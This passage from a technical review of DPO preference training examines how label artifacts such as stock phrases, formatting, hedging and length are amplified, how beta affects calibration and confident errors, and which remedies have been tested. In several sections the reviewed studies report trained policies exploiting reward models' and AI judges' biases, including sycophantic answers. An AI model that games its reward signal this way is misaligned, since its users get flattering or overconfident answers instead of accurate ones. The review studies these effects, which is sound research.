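The formula can understate the bias from a rare stock phrase. Suppose the larger model uses a phrase in 2% of its answers and the smaller one in 0.2%. The guesser is right only 50.9% of the time, because most pairs don't contain the phrase. But when exactly one answer in a pair contains it, that answer is preferred about ten times as often as it is rejected. DPO's optimum depends on this ratio, which is higher than the nine to one for the bullet points.

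Dataset-wide averages can also hide formatting differences that vary by subject. In mathematics, a model might use more bold text than the one it is paired with, but less in coding. The two differences could cancel out in the average, but a policy can distinguish the subjects and learn both.

Curci and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, using eleven style features such as bullet points, bold text and boxed answers, but not length. For a pair of OLMo 2 models whose answers were about equally long, a simple classifier ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so essentially every time.

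When the training answers came from just two models instead of many, the policies also ranked about 27 percentage points more of their training pairs correctly, but their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the two models' habits. A larger difference in quality between the two models might also make the pairs easier to rank. Curci and colleagues did not count bullet points or other habits in the trained policies' answers, so the evidence for exploitation is indirect.

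Using nine generators without a judge helped three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B's average benchmark gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The original data, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, gave a gain of 3.8 points, so greater variety made up only part of the difference.

### A stock phrase in Mandarin

Stock phrases are harder to judge than bullet points because most have legitimate uses. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, or "not X, but Y". It is useful for correcting a misunderstanding but unnecessary when nobody has suggested X. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human writers sampled. An AI annotator classed 53% of the models' uses as correct but unneeded, compared with a third of the human uses, though there were only 33 human uses in the sample.

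Both open model families with DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, used the phrase more after supervised fine-tuning and more again after DPO. In their preference data, preferred answers were 14.7% (Tülu 3) and 26.5% (OLMo 2) more likely than rejected ones to contain it. For a rare phrase, these differences correspond to label odds of about 1.15 and 1.27. If the phrase itself caused the preference, the optimal policy under ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1 would use it roughly four and ten times as often as the reference model.

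Peng and colleagues didn't retrain the models with the phrase removed from the data, so they can't show that its presence there affected how often the models used it. There is also little reason to blame DPO alone for the commercial models' habit, because ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the phrase less often than the human writers did.

AI evaluators may add to the problem. When Peng and colleagues rewrote unneeded contrasts as "Y, not X", three of five reward models scored the original wording higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't tied. Two AI judges also tended to favor answers that kept an unneeded contrast over versions that only stated Y, though one did so only slightly. Neither judge favored the construction more when the context called for it.

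### The missing beta sweep

No published study appears to count formatting or boilerplate across a sweep of beta. Ferrara et al., Zhang et al. and Shinoda et al. all kept DPO's beta at 0.1. Curci et al. tried values of 5 and 10 with a length-averaged loss, but only to choose the better setting for benchmarks. Peng et al. compared released checkpoints and trained no models. None of the five studies counts disclaimers or refusals before and after DPO.

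The signature experiment would be a good place to start, because the size of its bias is known. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy would use woman-coded names about 87% of the time and Black-coded names about 81%, so a higher beta should visibly reduce both rates. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 might change much less in a run of 1,000 steps, since the policy was still far from the optimum for 0.1.

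## Confidence: token probabilities and assured or hedged wording

Researchers use the word "confidence" for both the probability that a model assigns to its answer and how sure the wording sounds. The two can differ, since a model may assign a probability of 0.99 to every token of "It appears to be a dog", or write "It is definitely a dog" when several other answers were nearly as probable. DPO changes probabilities directly, while an assured tone is a feature of the text, like length, that the preference labels may or may not favor.

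### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

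Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, or 75%. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6 and gets 24 right, or 60%. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error, which weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, is 0.09. A model can have a low calibration error and still often be wrong. If it gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and gets half of them right, its calibration error is zero.

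*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why DPO tends to harm calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs. DPO fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, so its loss does not tie an answer's own probability to how often that answer is right.

The optimal policy shows how large the damage can be. Suppose a model gives the first of two answers a probability of 70%, and that answer is right in 70% of such cases. DPO then trains the model on pairs in which the right answer is always preferred. The first answer is preferred in 70% of the pairs, so the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$.

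| | Probability of the first answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 70% | 70% |
| Beta 1 | 84% | 70% |
| Beta 0.5 | 93% | 70% |
| Beta 0.1 | 99.99% | 70% |

Every label in this example is correct. The overconfidence comes entirely from amplification, and it grows as beta falls.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with different methods on the same data for seven tasks. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave its chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, both made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning was partly repairing earlier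 damage to its calibration.

### Near-certain errors

In the largest study of the problem, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models, trained only to continue text, and their instruction-tuned versions. They scored confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 scores 0.956. They then counted wrong answers that scored at least 0.95.

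| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, instruction-tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Near-certain errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Two human annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 493 were mistakes, such as naming Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*.

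Part of the increase is because the instruction-tuned models are near-certain about far more answers, including correct ones. Llama's near-certain correct answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996. But the share of near-certain answers that were wrong still rose by a factor of 3 to 10 across the five pairs, which is a serious problem for any system that accepts confident answers and sends doubtful ones to a person.

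The prompts also differed. Base models saw two worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models received the question in their chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format, between 49% and 85% of the increase disappeared in the three models they tested. They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their figures support this only for Mistral, where about 51% of the increase remained.

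None of this isolates the effect of DPO, because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training. A better comparison uses Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The base model made 63 near-certain errors. Supervised fine-tuning raised the count to 258, DPO to 621 and a final round of reinforcement learning to 852. DPO contributed 46% of the total rise, more than either of the other stages. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, which matters because the geometric mean depends on what else the answer contains. In the Zephyr family, near-certain errors rose from 13 to 655 at the DPO stage. The count of 13 is misleadingly low because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, whose less predictable words pulled its scores below 0.95. With the threshold at 0.80, that model made 1,473 confident errors, more than its base model.

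### One epoch at three betas

Huang and colleagues also varied beta. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B for one epoch (187 steps) on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The last column of the table gives the gap between the scores (logits) of the two most likely first tokens. A gap of 3.61 means the most likely token is about 37 times as probable as the second.

| | Near-certain errors | Accuracy | Calibration error | First-token gap |
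|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 | 3.61 |
| Beta 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 | 3.79 |
| Beta 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 | 3.90 |
| Beta 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 4.07 |

Every measure in the table gets worse as beta falls, as the standard account of beta predicts, but the effect on near-certain errors is small. A beta of 0.05 added 86 errors, or 5%, to the 1,615 the model made before training. The default of 0.10 added 15, and 0.20 slightly reduced the number. Another table in the paper gives 1,641 errors for the same run at 0.10, so a difference of 15 means little.

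The paper also gives three counts for the untouched starting model: 1,366, 1,615 and 1,630. Different prompts or scoring rules probably explain the spread, but it is larger than any effect in the sweep. The count of 1,615 is the right comparison here because it comes from the same test procedure.

Calibration error and the first-token gap are more informative than the count of wrong answers scoring above 0.95. Both rose even at a beta of 0.20, where the count fell. Most wrong answers score below 0.95, so a policy can become more confident in many of them without raising the count.

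The choice of preference data mattered at least as much as beta. One epoch on 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF at a beta of 0.10 produced 1,718 near-certain errors, more than UltraFeedback did at 0.05, but the first-token gap ended at 3.67, barely above its starting value. Near-certain errors can evidently increase without much growth in the average gap, which fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' view that growing gaps cause them.

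### Ten epochs and a capped margin

Longer training did much more damage. Huang and colleagues repeated the run at a beta of 0.10 for ten epochs, along with a modified loss they call BDM-DPO.

| Epoch | Errors, DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Errors, BDM-DPO | Accuracy, BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 1,610 | 47.5% |
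| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Under ordinary DPO, near-certain errors peaked at the eighth epoch, at 49% more than in the starting model. They then fell, but the model had not recovered, since accuracy kept dropping and calibration error kept rising. The figures for epochs 3 and 5 are unreliable because the main table disagrees with an appendix table, which implies about 2,046 and 2,231 errors. The two tables agree on epochs 1, 8 and 10. Few teams would train for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs, so the run is best read as a test of how seeing the same labels repeatedly affects a policy.

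BDM-DPO puts a ceiling on beta times the pair's margin $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDM}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\big)\Big],\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right).$$

Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops contributing to the gradient. The ceiling is lower for prompts where the reference model is unsure how to begin, as measured by $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the entropy of its first token. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Huang and colleagues set $M_0$ to 3.8 and $\gamma$ to 1 in their main description.

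At those settings the ceiling barely changes with uncertainty. Mistral's average first-token entropy on the test questions is 0.91 nats and its vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, which gives a ceiling of 3.48 instead of 3.8. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 near-certain errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine entropy-dependent ceilings produced between 138 and 143 each. Having a ceiling seems to help, but making it depend on entropy adds little. SLiC's loss has a similar cap, which didn't prevent over-optimisation in the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, so a ceiling may not protect answer quality in general.

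It is harder to explain why BDM-DPO's results barely change with beta. It produced 1,593 errors at a beta of 0.20, 1,591 at 0.10 and 1,599 at 0.05, with almost identical first-token gaps. A ceiling of 3.48 on $\beta\Delta$ permits a margin of 17 nats at 0.20 but 70 nats at 0.05, so a lower beta should still allow more drift. Huang and colleagues say the ceiling bounds the margin independently of beta, but in their formula the ceiling applies to the margin after it has been multiplied by beta.

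The effect of DPO also depends on the model. Qwen3 8B started with high first-token entropy (1.65 nats). Its first-token gap stayed at about 2.2, and BDM-DPO produced 3.4% more near-certain errors than ordinary DPO. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model behaved more like Mistral. Its errors rose from 102 to 132 between the first and second epochs of DPO, but only from 91 to 94 with the ceiling.

### Does the margin grow without limit?

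Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these results. They argue that because widening a pair's margin always lowers the DPO loss, training on facts the model hasn't learned drives the gap between the top two tokens towards infinity and the model's uncertainty towards zero.

The proof covers a pair that always receives the same label, the case behind Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO. If labels conflict, the conclusion fails. Let a share $q$ of the labels favour the first answer and the rest favour the second. The derivative of the average loss is then

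$$-\beta\big(q-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big),$$

which is zero at a finite margin, where $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=q$. A policy that memorises UltraFeedback's pairs, each labelled only once, escapes this limit. That may be why ten passes through the data did so much more harm than one.

A second gap in the argument is that a larger margin between the paired answers need not make the model more confident. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each have a probability of 0.3, and many other answers share the remaining 0.4. If training cuts the rejected answer to 0.003 and spreads the freed probability over those other answers, the margin grows by 4.6 nats, but the preferred answer is no more probable than before. In the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, preferred answers lost probability as training went on. The theorem also describes the training pairs, and the 22,267 test questions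 share only one trivial query with them. Overconfidence on new questions depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not address.

A policy can also become overconfident when the margin is finite. In the earlier example with labels split 70 to 30, the margin is finite at every beta, but the policy is badly overconfident at a beta of 0.1.

### Scores that models give themselves

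In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that models state outright by asking them to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Tulu 2's ratings were spread over much of the scale before DPO, but most were near the top afterward.

To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues used the DPO-trained Tulu 2 as a reward model. They attached either a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to existing answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, the implicit reward was higher for the copy with the high rating, even if the answer was bad. Preference datasets seldom contain such ratings, so the policy must have generalised from something else in the labels. Leng and colleagues did not trace the source, but it may be the preference for assured wording that audits have found in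 human votes.

High confidence ratings don't always mean worse calibration, since accuracy may rise too. Leng and colleagues compared a Mistral 7B model before and after DPO on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. Calibration error rose in six of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.019, and fell in the other six, by at most 0.041, so DPO had no consistent effect on this model's calibration.

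They then continued training with a loss that adds two comparisons to DPO. One favors a copy of the preferred answer with a high rating over a copy with a low one, and the other favors a copy of the rejected answer with a low rating over a copy with a high one. This lowered calibration error in eleven of the twelve cases. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered the error in all twelve cases, though usually by less, so DPO can reduce overconfidence as well as cause it.

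*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model that checks its own reasoning flagged a smaller share of its errors after DPO. The share fell from 67.8% to 44.7% and 46.3% in two versions trained on different kinds of reasoning pairs. Both versions made fewer errors, and the remaining ones may have been harder to spot. The paper also suggests that training on answers marked as correct may have taught the models to trust their own answers in general.

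### When the labels reward hedging

The clearest evidence about wording comes from models that describe images, and it points towards more hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined VLFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4V rated the answers. Among pairs of similar length, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones. After three epochs of DPO on these labels at a beta of 0.1, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges across three benchmarks. Uses of "seems to" and its variants rose from 100 to 407. On one benchmark, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

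These totals aren't adjusted for answer length, so longer answers could account for some of the growth. The phrases that the labels favoured most were also not the ones whose use grew most.

| Phrase | Uses in preferred answers, relative to rejected | Uses after DPO, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| "appear(s) to (be)" | 1.85 | 2.1 |
| "suggest(s)" or "suggesting" | 1.71 | 3.1 |
| "possibly" | 1.46 | 1.2 |
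| "indicate(s)" or "indicating" | 1.43 | 3.7 |
| "likely" | 1.33 | 2.6 |

If each phrase had a separate effect on the labels and training reached the optimum, even "likely" would rise about 17-fold at this beta. The policy probably learned a general preference for cautious, inferential language rather than a separate one for each phrase.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether AI judges reward such language when the facts stay the same. They took 96 answers, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added a stock opening and a closing sentence with no new information. Three recent AI judges all scored the altered answers higher on average. Because the edits were made together, the test can't separate the effect of hedging from that of padding.

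They then relabelled VLFeedback using a score for how well each answer matched the image, computed from the model's internal activity. Under these labels, hedging was almost equally common in preferred and rejected answers, with a ratio of 1.02. The preference for hedging had come from the AI judge, not from the answers available.

Whether the wording becomes more assured or more hedged therefore depends on the labels. Voters in Chatbot Arena tend to favour confident statements and mark down admissions of uncertainty, while GPT-4V favoured "appears to be". Neither style reliably indicates that a statement is true. Hedging is useful only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, so adding "appears to be" everywhere doesn't help the reader identify doubtful statements.

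Preference labels can directly reward confidence that matches accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) built preference pairs by correcting the confidence a model had stated for each claim in a long answer. The preferred version expressed less confidence in false claims and more in true ones, but its content was the same. DPO on these pairs reduced overconfidence in wrong claims.

The effect of beta on wording has not yet been measured. Liang and colleagues kept beta at 0.1, and Leng and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons used released models. In theory, lowering beta should strengthen whichever tone the labels favour, so it could make one policy more assertive and another more hesitant.

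## Remedies: controlled comparisons and published recipes

Raising beta reduces the effect of most label artifacts, but it does so by limiting everything the policy learns from the labels. A better remedy would leave less exploitation at the same win rate and the same KL divergence. Few published tests hold either of these fixed, but a fair test has to fix at least one, because any method will show little exploitation if its policy has barely moved from the reference model.

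### Changing beta during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, argue that the best beta depends on how different the two answers in a pair are. They trained Pythia models on the original HH-RLHF pairs, which they call "low gap", and on "high gap" pairs, in which the rejected answer was replaced with one written by a small fine-tuned model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap pairs, but a higher beta improved it on the high-gap pairs.

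Wu and colleagues attribute the second result to overfitting at low beta. Label artifacts may also contribute. One small model generated every rejected answer, as in half of the OLMo 3 pairs, so patterns in its writing help predict the label.

Their method sets a new beta for every batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin multiplied by $\beta_0$, $M_0$ is its running average, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch one point above the running average trains at a beta of 0.15, and one a point below trains at 0.05. The method adjusts beta by batch because separate values for each pair can make training unstable. It also filters out pairs with extreme margins, which may carry little information or have the wrong label. Wu and colleagues report improvements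 of more than 10% on models of three sizes.

The rule raises beta when the margin is large, whether the margin comes from quality, length or style. It could even amplify a subtle artifact. If two answers differ only in a polite closing line, their margin will tend to be small, so a batch of such pairs gets a lower beta, which strengthens the preference for the closing line.

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, instead adjusts beta according to measured drift. The method uses two rules:

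$$\beta_{\text{total}}=\beta_{\text{base}}(1+\lambda H),\qquad \beta_{\text{base}}\leftarrow\beta_{\text{base}}\exp\left(\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}\right).$$

The first rule raises beta on batches where the policy is uncertain, as measured by the entropy $H$. The second raises it gradually when a running average of KL exceeds a target, and lowers it when KL is below the target. The paper says that a high beta "causes excessive drift", the reverse of the standard account. That claim also conflicts with the second rule, which makes sense only if a higher beta reduces drift.

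The test was small, with about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, 120 training steps and one random seed on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. In a sweep over fixed betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the highest value was selected. On 50 prompts, the policy trained with that beta beat the starting model 92% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 200 other prompts, the adaptive policy beat the starting model 87% of the time and the fixed-beta policy 86%.

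These results are hard to reconcile because the two policies beat the starting model about equally often, so the Bradley–Terry model would predict a nearly even contest between them. The sweep of fixed betas may also have stopped too low. With the paper's setting of $\lambda=4$, an entropy score of 0.5 raises the controller's beta from its starting value of 0.1 to 0.3, so a fixed beta of 0.3 might have done as well as the controller.

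Chai reports neither final KL nor answer lengths, so the gain could come from a different amount of drift. In a sycophancy test, the result most relevant to label artifacts, AI judges preferred the adaptive policy to the fixed one 75% of the time. But on a set of safety prompts, the adaptive policy won only 30.5% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

### Updating the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep beta fixed and change the reference model during training. In the "soft" version, every step replaces the reference model's weights with a mixture of the policy's weights and its own:

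$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The "hard" version copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ steps.

They reason that DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as its margin grows. Preferred answers often lose probability during training, and once that weight is small, the loss may be too flat to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to zero and restores the original weight.

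As in repeated rounds of DPO, each reset lets the model drift further from the original, much as a lower beta would. The method therefore has to be compared at equal KL, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF at several betas and measured KL from the original model. GPT-4 then scored answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail.

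At low KL, the methods scored about the same. At higher KL, ordinary DPO's scores fell, while the versions with an updated reference model held up better and reached a higher peak. This is evidence that updating the reference model improves the tradeoff between score and KL, rather than just changing the KL. The improvement is modest, since all the average scores lie within about one point of each other. Longer answers could account for some of it, because level of detail is one of the scored qualities.

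Tests on AlpacaEval give a better idea of the role of length. Both models in this table are versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base model | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| | Soft update | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| | Hard update | 25.7 | 27.7 |
| Developers' chat model | DPO | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| | Soft update | 46.8 | 43.5 |
| | Hard update | 47.2 | 42.8 |

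For the fine-tuned base model, the gain remains after controlling for length. For the chat model, updating the reference raised the raw win rate by about nine points but the length-controlled rate by only about three, so most of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. The DPO figures also come from another team's runs of the same setup, so small differences in training could affect the comparison.

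The results on Pythia were less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with both kinds of update on three model sizes and two datasets, using one setting for each kind. The updated version won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. It lost more often than it won in the other four, all of which were on the two larger models.

### Changing how the loss counts tokens

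A third approach changes the loss. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SamPO adds up the log-ratios of 100 randomly chosen tokens from the preferred answer and all 100 from the rejected one. A small, equal rise in every token's log-probability therefore creates no margin between the two answers.

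Averaged over the random choice of tokens, SamPO's margin is

$$T_{\min}\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $T_{\min}$ is the length of the shorter answer. SamPO in effect compares per-token averages, then multiplies by a length so that beta stays on roughly its usual scale.

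Lu and colleagues tested whether length affects the loss by training the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The preferred answer was always longer in the first subset and always shorter in the second. DPO's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 with the first subset and 40.6 with the second, largely because its instruction-following score collapsed to 6%. SamPO's averages were 50.8 and 49.7. The subsets may differ in ways other than length, but training with SamPO on the same pairs avoided the collapse.

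Their main comparison trained on all of UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval to measure win rates.

| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B | Before | 5.1 | 10.0 | 262 |
| | DPO | 10.7 | 15.0 | 372 |
| | R-DPO | 7.5 | 13.4 | 250 |
| | SamPO | 11.8 | 17.6 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | Before | 22.6 | 22.9 | 421 |
| | DPO | 23.3 | 23.2 | 422 |
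| | R-DPO | 24.0 | 27.4 | 377 |
| | SamPO | 29.0 | 32.0 | 375 |

SamPO had higher win rates and shorter answers than DPO on both models. It still lengthened Tulu's answers by 77 tokens, compared with 110 for DPO. Some increase is expected because SamPO, like averaging, doesn't remove a preference for length in the labels.

Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with DPO and with SamPO, repeatedly updating the reference model. Both versions beat the starting model 73.6% of the time, but SamPO's summaries averaged 50 tokens and DPO's averaged 67. Without the updates, SamPO's summaries were longer, at 70 tokens to DPO's 54. SamPO won more often in that case, so its extra length may have helped it.

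SamPO outperformed DPO in a human evaluation, a result that is harder to attribute to an AI judge's bias toward longer answers. Annotators marked answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. They accepted 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The two methods differed most in logical reasoning, where errors should be easier to identify than in open conversation. These main comparisons do not include KL measurements, so they can't show whether SamPO is better at equal drift.

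Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, address a different weakness of the loss, which can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and shift it to answers outside the dataset. Their method, N-DPO, averages log-ratios over tokens and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,(\ln S_\theta-\ln S_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

$S$ is the sum of two geometric means, one for each answer's token probabilities. $S_\theta$ uses the policy's probabilities and $S_{\text{ref}}$ uses the reference model's. If the reference model's means are 0.4 for the preferred answer and 0.3 for the rejected one, a policy with means of 0.5 and 0.2 incurs no penalty, because the total is still 0.7. A policy with means of 0.3 and 0.1 incurs a penalty of $0.31\lambda$.

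On UltraFeedback, N-DPO's length-controlled win rates were higher than DPO's for all three models tested: 25.5% against 23.7% for Mistral 7B, 25.0% against 21.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 9.9% against 9.0% for OLMo 7B. N-DPO also did less damage to general abilities. DPO lowered the average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while N-DPO changed it by between −1.0 and +3.0 points.

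It is less clear that the penalty caused these gains. The search for N-DPO's settings covered 45 combinations, compared with nine for DPO. When Im and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the averaging, length-controlled win rates fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's scores differ by more than that between the paper's two tables, which give 25.0% and 29.4% for Llama.

N-DPO did not consistently reduce the loss of probability either. In the answers that Im and colleagues analysed, DPO lowered the average token's log-probability by 0.30 nats for Mistral and 0.16 for OLMo, while N-DPO lowered it by 0.48 and 0.38. This may be because the selected learning rates were about three times as high for N-DPO. These averages make it unlikely that the two methods drifted equally far from the reference model, although they don't measure KL divergence.

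In the same analysis, DPO's changes were concentrated in a small share of tokens. Tokens that lost more than 2 nats made up only 4.9% of all tokens for Mistral and 1.8% for OLMo, but accounted for about two thirds of the net fall in both models. Many were punctuation marks, line breaks and common words. OLMo's also included 37 end-of-answer markers. A policy that becomes less likely to produce this marker will tend to write longer answers, so a change to very few tokens could greatly affect length.

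### Penalising one artifact can strengthen another

Most remedies target a single feature, usually length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such remedies can cause "reward bias substitution", in which the policy stops exploiting that feature and starts exploiting another.

A simple model shows how. Suppose that the features of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a remedy subtracts $g$ points of reward per unit of length, the optimal policy's average of any other feature $f$ changes by

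$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},f).$$

Suppose longer answers also hedge more, with a correlation of 0.5. If both features are measured in standard deviations, a length penalty of 0.1 reduces hedging by half a standard deviation at a beta of 0.1 and by a full standard deviation at a beta of 0.05. The policy's answers sound more confident even though the reward for confidence has not changed. The same formula applies to real quality, so if longer answers tend to be better, the penalty makes answers worse, and more so at a lower beta.

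Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by what happens to quality and to artifacts the remedy did not target:

| | Other artifacts unchanged | Other artifacts change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses one reward, one remedy and one test set with four different reference models. Every score on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. But the features correlate differently in each reference model's answers, so the trained policies have four different outcomes. To distinguish them, a tester needs to sample answers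 from the policies before and after the remedy and measure both quality and the other artifacts.

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. The average answer was 204 tokens long with no penalty and 170 with the strongest one. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was the same at both settings, but accuracy on trivia questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%. The policies' stated confidence nevertheless rose from 0.80 to 0.84. It also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

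A second experiment tested two published methods for removing length bias from reward models. With answers to different prompts pooled, one method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

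Other artifacts, such as sycophancy, can also vary with length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. Making answers shorter could therefore make them more sycophantic, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

Defenders of single-feature penalties can reply that the GRPO result may reflect an excessive penalty, since the researchers set its size by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's preference for length. The fall in trivia accuracy may also have a simpler explanation, because a model that writes less may do less reasoning before it answers. The fall in accuracy would then explain the policy's overconfidence even if optimisation pressure had not moved to confident wording.

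The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, because it includes any change in another artifact, even a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second artifact shrinks along with the first, and the harm comes from lower quality. A team might also accept a contaminated success, since quality has risen and the team can correct the new artifact later. But it still needs to measure other features, because it can't tell which outcome it has by tracking only length.

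The impossibility proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference model. If they do come from it, and beta is known, a tester can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

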